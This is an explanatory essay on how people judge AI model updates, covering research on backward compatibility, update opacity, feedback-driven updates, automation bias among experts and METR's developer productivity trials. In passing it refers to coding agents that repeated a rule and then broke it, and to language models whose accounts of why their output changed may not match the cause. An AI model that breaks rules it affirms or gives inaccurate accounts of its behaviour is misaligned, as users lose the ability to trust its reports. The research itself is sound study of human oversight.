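Regressions do extra harm when they occur in cases where people have learned to trust the system. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, showed that a more accurate AI can make the person and the AI perform worse together. Their shorter paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), gives the example of a doctor who uses a system to predict which patients will return to hospital. The system is 95% accurate, and she has learned to trust it with elderly patients. An update raises its accuracy to 98% but introduces errors on elderly patients, where she still trusts it.

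Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves correct results with a compatibility score. If $h_1$ is the old version and $h_2$ the new one,

$$C(h_1,h_2) = \frac{\text{number of cases both versions get right}}{\text{number of cases the old version gets right}}$$

A score of 1 means no regressions. In the earlier example, the old agent succeeded on 80% of tasks and the new one regressed on 5%, so the score is 0.75/0.80, or about 0.94. A lower score does not always matter to a particular user. Bansal and colleagues call an update *locally compatible* with a user if the new version is right in every case where the old one was right and she trusted it. A regression in a case she always checked herself does not violate this condition.

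They tested the effect in an online game. Workers had to decide whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. The game assigned defects at random, so workers could not learn to recognise them, but they could learn when Marvin was wrong. It might, for example, be wrong about every blue square. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, and accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents. Workers could instead have the right answer computed for them, which earned nothing. The game showed them the result after each decision.

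Marvin began with an accuracy of 80%. After 75 of the 150 objects, some workers got a version that was 85% accurate. One group got a compatible update, which only removed errors, so Marvin might still be wrong about small blue squares but now be right about large ones. Another group got an incompatible update, which also introduced new errors. Workers with the compatible update did better than workers with no update. Those with the incompatible update did worse than workers with no update, even though their version of Marvin was more accurate than the original.

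A worker who knows exactly when to trust Marvin earns an average of 3.2 cents per object at 80% accuracy and 3.4 cents at 85%. Over the last 75 objects, the better version is therefore worth at most 15 cents more to her, while accepting a single new error costs her 16 cents. A worker who doesn't notice a compatible update earns no less than before, because she just keeps computing some answers that Marvin would now get right.

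This result depends on errors being expensive and on the game ending soon after the update. If a worker accepts five new errors while learning Marvin's new weaknesses, she loses 80 cents. At 0.2 cents per object, she needs 400 more objects to earn that back, and after that she is better off with the update. A trial period could therefore lead her to reject a version that would have helped in the long run.

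Learning where an AI fails takes time even in a simple game. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a worker whose AI was wrong about all small circles. She first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and made most of her mistakes in the first 45 rounds. She also saw the result of every decision immediately. A user whose agent makes a mistake in a file she does not open gets no such feedback, so after an incompatible update she could take much longer to learn where the agent fails.

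Developers can reduce regressions during training. Training normally adjusts a model to minimise a loss $L$, which is large when the model gives the correct answer $y$ a low probability. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty for new errors:

$$L_c = L(x,y,h_2) + \lambda\,\mathbb{1}[h_1(x)=y]\;L(x,y,h_2)$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[h_1(x)=y]$ is 1 if the old version got example $x$ right and 0 otherwise. With $\lambda = 1$, errors on examples that the old version got right count double. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer regressions but can lower overall accuracy.

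Without the penalty, compatibility was often poor. The researchers trained simple models to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger training sets always produced better predictions overall, but the compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. With the penalty, the researchers could often raise compatibility considerably with little loss of accuracy. A jump from 200 to 5,000 examples is larger than many updates, so these scores don't show how often a modern AI agent regresses.

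### Update opacity

A user who notices that two versions disagree still has to decide which one to believe. One obstacle is what Hatherley calls *update opacity*, where even experts cannot say why the current version of a model gives a different output from the previous version for the same input. Explaining the current output does not solve this problem. A heatmap may show which part of a scan led the new version to its diagnosis, but not why the old version reached a different one.

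Hatherley suggests that users who face such disagreements may defer to the new version because they are mentally exhausted or assume that the latest version must be better. Opacity would then lead directly to false acceptance, in a way that resembles automation bias. His argument is philosophical, and he does not test how often people respond this way. The face-recognition experiment also raises doubt about how often users face this situation, since they must notice a change before it can confuse them.

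One objection is that human experts also change their advice without explaining why. Hatherley replies that a patient can ask a doctor for her reasons, and that a doctor's advice is less likely to change drastically because of minor new information. The first point is less clear for language models, which will also answer if asked why. But their answer may not describe what caused the change, and the coding agents that repeated a rule and then broke it give users reason to be wary.

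Developers could try to explain directly why two versions gave different diagnoses, using what Hatherley calls *bi-factual* explanations. He warns that these would only approximate how the models really work, and that a plausible but inaccurate explanation could make users overconfident. They would also give users more to read.

A hospital that records which diagnoses turned out to be right can learn which version is more accurate without an explanation of why they differ. Explanations matter more when outcomes arrive late or not at all, or when a user has far fewer cases than the comparison requires.

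## When the user's own feedback produced the update

A user who has corrected an agent knows what the update was supposed to fix, so she knows what to look for in the new version. She has also put work into the update and may assume that her work improved the agent. Solomon and colleagues used their grid game to test how well people in this position judge the result.

### Five rounds of correction

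The researchers recruited 308 people online and analysed the results of 280, leaving out those who gave no relevant corrections or failed an attention check. In the game, an agent moved around a board, gaining 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and losing 2 for a red one, 3 for entering lava and 0.1 for each step. Participants took a quiz on the game and played three practice rounds before watching the agent play. They went through its latest run and, wherever they disagreed with a move, entered the one they preferred.

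Solomon and colleagues used each participant's corrections to choose among six policies they had trained in advance, rather than to retrain the agent. Each policy had different priorities, such as a stronger or weaker aversion to lava. After each of the five rounds, the software compared policies close to the current one and offered as the update whichever agreed most with all the participant's corrections so far. The researchers told participants that updates could make the agent better or worse.

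| Group | People | What they saw after each update |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstration | 69 | A notice of the update; the new version took over automatically |
| Same board | 62 | Both versions side by side on the board they had just corrected |
| Random board | 76 | Both versions on a board drawn at random from a set of 18 |
| Contrast board | 73 | Both versions on a board where their scores differed most |

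Participants who saw a demonstration then chose whether to keep the new version or go back to the old one. A choice counted as correct overall if the chosen version had the higher average score across the 18 boards, and as correct locally if that version did better on the board the participant had corrected.

The contrast-board group made the most correct choices overall, significantly more than any other group. The same-board group did best locally, although its lead over the group without a demonstration was not significant. The two groups differed most sharply as follows:

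| | Same board | Contrast board |
|---|---|---|
| Correct locally, when the update helped | 89.8% | 77.7% |
| Correct overall, when the update did not help | 42.0% | 72.7% |

People who saw the corrected board accepted 58% of the updates that had made the agent worse or left it unchanged, compared with 27% for people who saw the contrast board. When the update helped, the contrast board improved people's overall choices only slightly.

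Better choices about updates led to better final agents. The contrast-board group's agents scored 9.77 on average, compared with 9.02 for the random-board group and 8.11 for the group without a demonstration. The 1.66-point gap between the highest and lowest averages is a little less than the value of one green ball. It overstates the benefit of the contrast board, because the group without a demonstration couldn't reject a bad update.

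At the end, each participant chose whether they or the agent would play a round that determined their bonus. The contrast-board group delegated most often, but its lead was significant only over the random-board group, in a one-sided test. A stronger result is that people in the contrast-board group who delegated had better agents than those who chose to play. No other group showed this difference. The contrast-board group's trust therefore had better resolution, meaning that it better distinguished good agents from poor ones.

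Participants' satisfaction with the demonstrations did not show which were most useful. Average satisfaction was similar for the same board (4.98), the contrast board (4.90) and the random board (4.61). The same-board group agreed most that the demonstrations had helped them see how their feedback changed the agent. This was reasonable, since they saw its effect on the board they had corrected, but they could not tell from that whether the agent had improved elsewhere.

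### Faith in feedback or a misleading board

Solomon and colleagues conclude that people who did not see a contrast board often assumed by default that the update was an improvement. Their data are consistent with this, but they did not ask participants what they expected. Results from the group without a demonstration don't show what people expected either, because that group had no choice to make. Its rate of "correct choices" measures how often updates helped. The new version did better on the corrected board in 74% of that group's comparisons, and across boards in 65%.

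Given these rates, it is reasonable for participants to lean somewhat towards accepting updates. If 65% of updates help, and wrongly accepting an update does as much harm as wrongly rejecting one, a participant should reject an update only when her evidence is at least 0.65/0.35, or about 1.9, times as likely after a bad update as after a good one.

The 42% could also come from generalising too far from one board. The software chose each update based on how well it agreed with the participant's corrections, and the latest corrections came from the board that the same-board group saw next. An update was therefore likely to do well on that board even if it did badly on others.

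The published rates limit how often this could have happened. Out of 100 updates, 65 helped overall and 35 did not, but 74 did better on the corrected board. Since only 65 updates helped, at least nine of those 74 must have been unhelpful, and all 35 unhelpful updates could have been among them. So between 26% and 100% of the unhelpful updates looked like improvements on the corrected board. If the true share was 58%, a participant who had no faith in her own feedback and picked whichever version did better on the corrected board would be right about 42% of the unhelpful updates. The same-board group could reject updates, so its rates may have been somewhat different. Someone should be able to calculate the share directly from the data the researchers have posted.

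An experiment on teaching robots also suggests that repeating a corrected case provides little information. In *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, Sena and Howard (2019) asked 36 workers at a plant nursery to teach a robot arm to lift plants out of a tray of 100 and drop them in a bin. The workers guided the arm by hand and could give as many demonstrations as they liked within 15 minutes. Sena and Howard measured teaching efficiency as the share of the 100 plants that the robot could then handle, divided by the number of demonstrations. A worker whose robot could handle 80 plants after four demonstrations would score 20%.

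| What the robot did during teaching | Average efficiency |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.78% |
| Repeated the plant it had just learned | 13.89% |
| Tried plants that the teacher chose | 15.34% |
| Tried the four corner plants and the centre one | 23.54% |

Only the last condition was significantly better than the others. A robot that can repeat the case it has just learned may still fail on the other side of the tray, so its success gives the teacher little idea of what else it needs to learn. The teachers who chose their own tests did not do much better, which is discouraging if we expect users to find an update's faults by testing it. The comparison is not entirely fair, because teachers in the last condition saw five attempts after each demonstration and those in the second saw only one. Another limitation is that Sena and Howard measured how well people taught, which depends on how well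 they judge the robot but is not a direct measure of it.

If participants in the grid game were mostly following the board in front of them, the contrast board may have worked by giving them better evidence, without changing what they believed about feedback. The contrast board could also mislead them. Suppose an update gains 4 points on one board and loses 1 point on each of the other 17. Its average change is (4 − 17)/18 = −0.7, but the board with the largest difference is the one where it improved. Cases like this could explain some of the 27% of unhelpful updates that the contrast-board group accepted.

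The grid game also can't show how giving feedback affects the way people judge updates, because everyone in it gave some. A better test would pair each participant with a second person who saw the same boards and updates but made no corrections. If participants accepted more bad updates than their partners, the difference would come from having given the feedback.

### Correcting a face detector

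Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, included people who gave no feedback. They recruited 157 online workers and analysed the results of 153. Participants saw photographs in which a system had supposedly drawn a box around each human face. The researchers had placed the boxes by hand so they could control exactly how many mistakes people saw.

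Everyone reviewed three rounds of 30 photographs. In one group, 78 people corrected the boxes, deleting wrong ones and drawing missing ones. The researchers told them the system would learn from their corrections and had them wait 45 seconds between rounds while it supposedly did so. The other 75 only marked each result as correct or incorrect and believed their answers would go to the researchers at the end.

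In each group, the system's accuracy rose from 70% to 80% to 90% for some people, stayed at 80% for others, and fell from 90% to 80% to 70% for the rest. Everyone saw the system make 18 mistakes across 90 photographs, and only the timing of the mistakes differed.

Honeycutt and colleagues found that people who gave feedback trusted the system less and thought it less accurate than people who gave none, whether its accuracy rose, stayed flat or fell. The effects were modest, with feedback accounting for about 4% of the variation in estimated accuracy and 5% of the variation in trust. The researchers had expected feedback to increase trust in the improving system and reduce it in the others, because earlier studies had found that people trust a team leader more when the leader considers their input and less when the leader ignores it.

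Participants also rated how much the system had changed between the first and last rounds. Ratings were most positive among people whose system had improved, less positive among those whose system had stayed the same, and least positive among those whose system had got worse. Giving feedback did not significantly affect these ratings.

The ratings responded more to improvement than to decline. The average rating for the improving system was 1.37 standard deviations above the rating for the flat one, while the rating for the declining system was only 0.50 below it, even though accuracy had changed by 20 points in both cases. This is better evidence that people assume improvement by default than anything in the grid game, but there is no sign that giving feedback caused it. People may also have been reluctant to choose a critical answer.

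Participants who gave feedback also rated whether the system had used it correctly. They agreed more strongly that it had when accuracy rose than when it stayed flat. Those whose system became less accurate did not differ significantly from either group, so a 20-point decline did not clearly lead them to doubt that the system had learned from them. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that these participants had made the most corrections in the last round and so remembered giving the system a lot of information. With about 26 people per condition, the experiment could also have missed a real difference.

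The researchers think that feedback lowered trust because it drew attention to errors. People could move on quickly when the boxes were right but had to stop and work when the boxes were wrong, so they may have remembered the mistakes better. The extra work may also have annoyed them. The experiment cannot separate these explanations from the effects of the 45-second waits or of being told that the system would learn, because only the people who gave feedback experienced either.

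### Separating level from change

The grid game experiment suggests that people are too generous to updates made from their feedback, while the face detector experiment suggests that giving feedback makes people harsher. Both can be true, because Honeycutt and colleagues' main result concerns the level of accuracy and trust, whereas accepting an update depends on the change from one version to the next.

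Suppose that correcting a system lowers a user's estimate of its accuracy by a fixed amount $b$, whichever version she is using. Her estimate of the change is then

$$(p_{\text{new}} - b) - (p_{\text{old}} - b) = p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}}$$

If $b$ is 8 points, a decline from 80% to 70% looks to her like a decline from 72% to 62%. She underrates both versions but gets the difference right. She could also think poorly of an agent and still overrate its latest update.

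There is a hint of this second pattern in the grid game. Participants rated their trained agent's skill against their own on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant equal. The average rating was 3.13 in the same-board group and 3.64 in the contrast-board group. The same-board group had accepted more than half of the unhelpful updates, yet on average considered the agent worse than themselves. A developer who saw only the low ratings might wrongly conclude that these users were hard to please.

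The constant $b$ is a simplification. If correcting errors makes them more memorable, each error might count, say, 1.3 times as much. A system that was 90% accurate would then seem 87% accurate, and one that was 70% accurate would seem 61% accurate. The decline would look like 26 points instead of 20, so giving feedback should make people more sensitive to change. Honeycutt and colleagues found no sign that the effect of feedback depended on the trend in accuracy, which fits a constant better, but their groups were small.

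When people can't see how much something has changed, they may also judge the change by overall performance. In *The effects of task difficulty, novelty and the size of the search space on intrinsically motivated exploration* (2014), people played simple games and then rated how much they had improved. Their ratings were unrelated to their real improvement (a correlation of 0.10) but followed their average performance quite closely (0.58). However, they were judging themselves, and most had hardly improved. The face detector's accuracy changed by 20 points, which was much easier to notice. A user whose agent has changed only slightly might judge the change by her general opinion of the agent.

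The two experiments also gave people very different evidence. In one, participants saw 30 results from each supposed version and could tell at a glance whether a box contained a face. They only had to keep a rough tally, and a correct count would have given the exact accuracy because the researchers had fixed the number of errors. The photographs were new in each round, so the system could not appear to improve just by repeating the corrected cases.

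In the grid game, by contrast, a run could take up to 70 moves. Participants saw one run of each version on one board, then had to choose the version that would do better across 18 boards. They couldn't learn how the agents behaved on boards they had not seen, however carefully they watched. The same-board group's 89.8% shows that participants could judge the board in front of them well enough.

A user who corrects an AI system's categories for her expenses is more like the people who corrected face boxes. She will probably notice a large change in accuracy, although correcting so many errors may make her underrate the system. A user who corrects an agent that manages her project documents is more like the participants in the grid game. If she repeats the task she complained about and the agent gets it right, she is likely to accept the update whether or not it has harmed her other work.

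Older research on automation predicts part of this. Operators lose trust in a machine when they see it fail, so people who have to repair a system's failures could be expected to trust it less. But the operators in those experiments did not train the machine, so the research does not predict whether people who train a machine will attribute its improvement to their own teaching.

### What people believe about an agent they are teaching

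Users who see only part of an agent's behaviour have to infer the rest from assumptions about how it learns. They may wrongly assume that it has learned everything they taught it. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, measured this error by subtracting a learner's real performance from the teacher's estimate of it. In their simulations, idealised teachers who received no signal from the learner substantially overestimated its performance when it started with the wrong assumptions or lacked a concept it needed.

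The researchers then asked 87 people to teach a virtual character to sort objects into three bins. Some objects belonged in the nearest bin and others in the bin of the same shape. For some participants, the researchers prevented the character from using shape, so no number of examples could teach it the shape rule. Everyone taught twice, once with no response from the character and once with the character guessing which bin was right before each example.

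With the guesses, estimated performance was significantly closer to real performance on the rule that the character could not learn. Teachers also gave the character more examples of that rule before they realised it would never learn it. The guesses always came in the second session, so practice may have contributed. But without them, teachers could not tell a slow learner from one that would never learn.

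Some cues give a false impression of learning. In *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026) reviewed 20 papers on teaching robots, including several in which the robot learned nothing during the lesson. They found that scripted movements and gaze were enough to make people adjust their teaching as if the robot were learning, for example by exaggerating their actions. They call this an "illusion of perceived learning".

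*Robots Show Us How to Teach Them* (Vollmer, Mühlig and colleagues, 2014) found that a robot's feedback strongly influences how people demonstrate an action. People might demonstrate more clearly for any pupil who seems to be paying attention, so this finding doesn't prove that they believed the robot was learning.

Huang and colleagues found that people can misread even an accurate cue. In a second experiment with 17 students, a real robot looked towards the bin it predicted for each object. Nine students realised that its gaze was related to what it had learned. The other eight thought it was watching the object or acknowledging the lesson, partly because looking down at the nearest bin resembled a nod. Users of language models may make a similar mistake when an agent replies that it has understood a correction.

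A system may also learn something different from what the teacher meant. Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, asked 150 people to teach a virtual robot a puzzle by showing it three tokens at a time. The robot learned whatever the tokens had in common, or that they all differed in some respect. Someone who wanted to teach "large" but showed three small tokens would teach it "small". Participants also typed what they were trying to teach, but the robot could not read what they typed.

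One group of 50 was told after each turn whether the robot had learned anything. Another received a score that also reflected whether the robot had learned what they intended, and a third received neither. All three groups saw the robot attempt the puzzle every five turns.

| Feedback to the teacher | Concepts taught, as a share of the maximum | "I have taught [it] several concepts" (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
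| Whether the robot learned what the teacher intended | 80.9% | 3.32 |
| Whether the robot learned anything | 73.4% | 3.56 |
| None | 68.3% | 2.86 |

The people who taught the robot the most were not the most confident that they had taught it a lot. Richter and colleagues don't report whether the difference in confidence was significant, but a message that only confirms learning may make teachers feel successful even when the robot has learned the wrong thing. An update notice that says "trained on your feedback" has the same weakness. On average, all three groups disagreed that they had a correct idea of how the robot learned (2.06 to 2.28 out of 5), so the better feedback improved teaching without making people feel that they understood the robot.

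Teachers also seem to assume that a learner is short-sighted. In *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) had people train artificial dogs with rewards and punishments. The dogs differed in how heavily they discounted later rewards. A perfect teacher would have trained them all equally easily, but people taught more efficiently the more heavily a dog discounted later rewards. An earlier version of the paper (Chuang, Zhang and Ma, 2020) reported that showing people how their feedback would change the learner helped only weakly.

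If users think about agents in this way, they may expect a correction to affect only the action they corrected, and so see little reason to look for side effects elsewhere. Chuang and colleagues did not test this, but it would help explain why re-testing the corrected case feels sufficient.

Teachers may also blame themselves when the learner fails. In *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes* (2016), 11 people taught a robot to dance the Hokey Pokey. Nine believed they had taught well, but four blamed some of the robot's failures on mistakes in their own demonstrations, such as skipping a move. A user who decides that her instructions were unclear will not blame the update for the failure, and may give the agent more feedback.

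These beliefs mostly favour the update, but people can miss real learning. Hilpert, Baraka and colleagues (2025), in *Can you see how I learn?*, showed 34 people videos of two simulated robots at early, middle and late stages of training. One cleaned a room, and the other pushed a box of medicine across a table. Viewers' average estimates of how much each robot had learned closely followed its progress. But both robots improved throughout, so a viewer who simply assumed that training works would also have given rising estimates.

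The individual comments were less accurate. In *Grounding Insight*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) reexamined the 816 written responses and found that people often mistook exploration for aimlessness and overlooked gradual improvement. One viewer wrote, "The robot is not learning here at all". The researchers conclude that people tend to equate learning with visible success, although agents often learn most while they appear to be failing.

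This happens because many agents learn the value of a move from the value of the move that follows it. After each move, the agent works out how far its old estimate was off, using the discount factor $\gamma$:

$$\text{error} = \text{points just earned} + \gamma \times \text{estimate for the next move} - \text{old estimate for this move}$$

It then changes the old estimate by a fraction of this error. Suppose the fraction is 0.1, $\gamma$ is 0.95, all estimates start at zero, and the agent earns 1 point for reaching an exit five moves away. The first time it reaches the exit, only the estimate for the last move changes, from 0 to 0.1. If it repeats the route, the estimate for the fourth move rises to 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.0095. The estimate for the first move does not change until the fifth success, so the agent may start as badly as before even though it has learned something each time.

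A user who watched those first runs and said the agent had not improved could be right about the update, because a policy's value depends on what the agent does. But she would be wrong to conclude that the agent could not learn, and if she gave up or switched to a different kind of correction, she might miss an improvement that was only a few runs away.

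## Whether expertise protects the judgement

The people who corrected the grid-game agents and the face boxes had never used those systems before. An experienced user might judge an update better, but it depends on what she has experience of. For example, an accountant who has prepared tax returns with the same AI agent for a year has task expertise, because she knows tax law and can recognise a wrong deduction. She also has system expertise, because she knows that the agent handles salaries well but confuses two kinds of pension. She may still lack evaluation expertise, which means knowing how many returns to test a new version on, which ones to choose, and how to stop her hopes from influencing the scores. Studies of "experts" and automation mostly concern people with task expertise.

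### Professional pilots and a false fire warning

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested expert pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, which are highly automated and show flight information on computer screens. The pilots flew simulated flights. In some events, the automation failed to report a problem, so the pilots could miss it. In another, it falsely warned of an engine fire, so they could make an error by acting on the warning. Aviation Today reported that virtually all the pilots shut down the engine, although they later said that the message alone was not enough to justify doing so.

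The pilots shut down the engine on less evidence than they later said they needed. This weakens the case that they were being reasonably cautious, although shutting down an engine on weak evidence can be reasonable, because ignoring a real fire could be far worse than losing an engine unnecessarily.

Some of the pilots may have believed that they had seen confirming evidence. Mosier and colleagues found that when the pilots described how they had made their decisions, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. Some students in the space-capsule experiment similarly misreported the nitrogen flow. Expertise may even make such errors more likely, because someone who knows which signs accompany an engine fire can fill in more of them. An experienced user who knows what a successful fix looks like could likewise remember the new version behaving that way when it had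 not.

Mosier and colleagues also varied whether pilots had to account for their performance, which made no significant difference. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. This appeared only in a later analysis, and pilots who had checked carefully may simply have been more willing to describe themselves as accountable.

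The experiment shows that professional training does not make people immune to automation bias. It cannot show whether pilots are more or less prone to the bias than novices, because no novices flew the same flights. Skitka's students are a poor comparison group because they did a simpler task with different events after only brief practice. Her report also mentions a companion study at NASA in which automation bias persisted among two-pilot crews, but that study had no pilots flying alone for comparison.

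### Insects, experts and first impressions

Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, gave experienced people and novices the same task. They recruited 116 people and analysed the results of 111. About half had taken at least a year of university courses in entomology, the study of insects and related animals. The others, mostly computing students, knew little or nothing about it.

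All participants reviewed the same 40 photographs. Each came with a name supposedly chosen by an image classifier and an overlay marking the parts of the picture that supported that name. In fact, an entomologist had supplied both, and had made 19 of the names right and 21 wrong. Some participants saw all the right names first, while others saw all the wrong ones first. After every five photographs, they rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

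For some people, the system went from always right to always wrong, and for others the reverse happened. This imitated an extreme update, although nobody mentioned one. Novices' trust did not differ significantly between the two orders, either on average or in how it changed. Novices also overestimated the system's accuracy.

The experienced participants noticed when the system got worse. Those who saw the right names first started with high trust and lost it as the errors appeared, and 21 of the 28 said afterwards that their trust had fallen. Improvement affected their trust much less. Of the 27 who saw the wrong names first, only eight said their trust had risen, while 11 described strong distrust and five said their trust had fallen. One had noticed that the system got much better but still distrusted it because "the misidentifications it made were too scandalous".

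Knowledge of the task seems to protect people from accepting a bad change but leave them slow to accept a good one. Their reluctance was partly reasonable, because the researchers asked how much participants trusted the system based on everything they had seen so far, and 21 errors in 40 attempts gave them little reason to trust it. An announced update would have given them a reason to set the early errors aside. The two groups may also have differed in more than their knowledge of entomology, since computing students may have their own views about software.

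The novices probably could not see most of the errors. Suppose a user recognises a wrong output with probability $r$ and mistakes a right output for a wrong one with probability $f$. If the system's real error rate is $e$, the rate she sees is

$$e_{\text{seen}} = r\,e + f\,(1-e)$$

She therefore sees a change in the real error rate as only $(r-f)$ times its actual size. The table shows how three invented users would see an update that doubles the error rate from 20% to 40%. The last column uses the earlier formula for detecting a difference between two versions.

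| User | Errors seen, old version | Errors seen, new version | Tasks needed per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises every error | 20% | 40% | about 80 |
| Expert ($r=0.9$, $f=0.05$) | 22% | 39% | about 110 |
| Novice ($r=0.3$, $f=0.1$) | 14% | 18% | about 1,300 |

The expert learns far more from each result than the novice does, but even the expert has to examine more than a hundred results from each version to detect a very large decline.

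### When only the explanations change

Knowledge of a subject also affects how people read an AI system's explanations. Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, had online participants make 30 decisions with help from an AI model and announced an update after the first 15. With each recommendation, the model highlighted the two facts that contributed most to it. For one group, the updated model highlighted the same two facts as the old one would have. For a second group, about one of the two was different, and for a third, nearly always both. Everyone received the same recommendations, so any difference in trust between the groups had to come from the explanations.

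One experiment, with 361 people in the analysis, was about whether mushrooms were poisonous, a subject most people know little about. The other was about whether borrowers would repay their loans, which people have common-sense ideas about. In a pilot survey, 184 people chose the borrower's income, credit score and loan amount as relevant, and dismissed facts such as the month of the loan. In one half of the loan experiment (394 people), the AI's old version highlighted facts that people thought irrelevant, and changed explanations introduced relevant ones. In the other half (412 people), the old version highlighted relevant facts, and changed explanations introduced irrelevant ones.

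In the mushroom experiment, changing the explanations had no reliable effect on how often people adopted the model's advice or on their stated trust. In the loan experiment, it also had no reliable effect on adoption, but stated trust rose by 0.27 standard deviations when the explanations became much more sensible and fell by 0.20 when they became much less so, compared with people whose explanations stayed the same. Both confidence intervals just include zero. The effect was clearer among people who had correctly answered all three questions about how the old version worked, whose trust rose or fell by 0.52 standard deviations.

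A little knowledge therefore let people judge the update, but they judged it by how sensible it looked. A version that cites credit scores seems better than one that cites the month, even if both give the same advice. As a result, a knowledgeable user could accept an update that improves only the explanations, or distrust one that relies on a real pattern she did not know about.

Participants who thought the explanations had changed more also tended to think the new version was more accurate. Among people who had understood the old version, this held for both subjects. Wang and Yin suspect that people assumed updates make models better, and so took a larger change as a sign of a larger improvement. Participants gave both opinions in the same questionnaire, so the first need not have caused the second. If Wang and Yin are right, understanding the old version well could mislead users, because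 they would notice changes more easily and mistake them for improvements.

Wang and Yin compared a subject that laypeople know with one they don't, rather than comparing experts with novices. A loan officer might react differently from someone who has only borrowed money. She may know, for instance, that some odd-looking facts predict default.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Even people who know their work well can be wrong about whether a tool helps them do it. In early 2025, METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers of open-source software. The developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they already knew, with AI randomly allowed or disallowed for each task. They predicted beforehand that AI would reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%. AI actually made tasks take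 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, as METR (2026) restates the result.

On a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the average developer using AI would have needed 119 minutes but believed she finished in 80. Experience with the tasks barely changed the developers' opinion. They did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they never saw how long the same task would have taken the other way. Someone who has switched to a new version of an agent likewise doesn't see how the old version would have done on the same task.

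The trial compared AI with no AI, and participants were not asked to compare two versions, so it does not measure how often people falsely accept updates. The slowdown was also measured with tools from early 2025. In August 2025, METR started a second experiment with more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial.

| Developers | Predicted or estimated change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
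|---|---|---|
| First trial, their forecast | −24% | |
| First trial, their later belief | −20% | |
| First trial, measured | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second experiment, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second experiment, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the newer estimates unreliable and probably too pessimistic about AI. More developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they withheld some tasks for the same reason. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably discouraged people too. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard for them to say how long a task had taken.

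METR nevertheless thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the new data suggest a material speedup. A developer's belief that AI made her 20% faster was therefore probably wrong in early 2025 but could be right a year later.

The developers' predictions still contained some information. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the newer data and estimated that AI made developers 6% faster overall, but 12% faster on tasks they had predicted it would shorten substantially. They made these predictions before they knew whether they could use AI. If the difference is real, the developers had some idea of where AI would help, even though the first group had been badly wrong about how much. For an update, this suggests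 asking experienced users which tasks have changed and measuring the size of the change separately.

Self-reports have become more favourable to AI, but they measure value rather than speed. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI. Respondents estimated a gain of 1.4 to 2 times, according to O'Reilly's *Coding Was Never a Bottleneck*. Value and speed can differ because people choose different work when they have AI. A researcher might use it to build an interactive display of her data in an hour instead of a week, but if she would never have spent a week on it, she has not gained a week's worth of value. The survey therefore doesn't contradict the trials, and its results still depend on how well people can imagine their work without AI.

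### Which expertise should help

Task expertise is necessary for judging most updates, because a person who cannot tell a correct tax return from an incorrect one cannot reliably count how many the AI gets right. The developers' mistake shows that task expertise is not enough. Expertise in evaluation should add the most to it, but this is an inference from what the judgement requires, since none of these experiments compared trained testers with other users.

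METR's second experiment illustrates some of what the skill involves. One developer admitted, "I am actually heavily biased sampling the issues", after avoiding tasks that would be painful without AI. The researchers asked participants about such choices, worked out which way they would distort the estimate, and did not treat the estimate as reliable. A user can distort her own comparison just as easily by giving the new version only the tasks she expects it to do well. Knowing about selection could stop her from concluding that the update helped when her tests cannot show it, though it would not improve her data.

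System expertise has more mixed effects. A long-time user knows which jobs she has stopped checking, so she can look there for the most harmful regressions. But she may go on trusting the agent with those jobs, which is how workers lost money after an incompatible update in the assembly-line game. People familiar with a system also may not know what has changed. The experienced users who kept diaries about face-recognition models gave conflicting accounts of how the two versions worked.

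Familiarity can also distort the choice of tests. Suppose the accountant's agent does 100 equally common kinds of job, and she knows that the old version fails on 20 of them. An update fixes 10 of those failures but breaks 15 of the 80 kinds that used to work, so the agent now succeeds on 75 instead of 80. If she tests only the 20 known weak spots, she sees successes rise from zero to 10. She can't find any regressions, because they can occur only where the old version succeeded. The better she knows the old version's faults, the more easily she can put together a set of tests on which no update can do worse than the old version. She would learn more by including the returns she stopped checking months ago.

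## How results reach the person judging

Users, expert or not, can judge an update only from the outcome feedback that reaches them. If the accountant includes the returns she stopped checking in her tests, she still has to find out whether the new version got them right. A total that doesn't add up shows within minutes, but a wrongly claimed deduction may not surface until an audit years later, if at all.

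### Gauges and impressions

In the pasteurisation experiments, the operator could read the milk's temperature whether or not she agreed with the automatic controller, but someone who asks a language model for advice about a lease has no such display. The table compares typical cases.

| Outcome feedback | Operator of a plant or aircraft | User of a language model or agent |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Often seconds or minutes | Seconds if a program crashes; months, or for ever, if advice was wrong |
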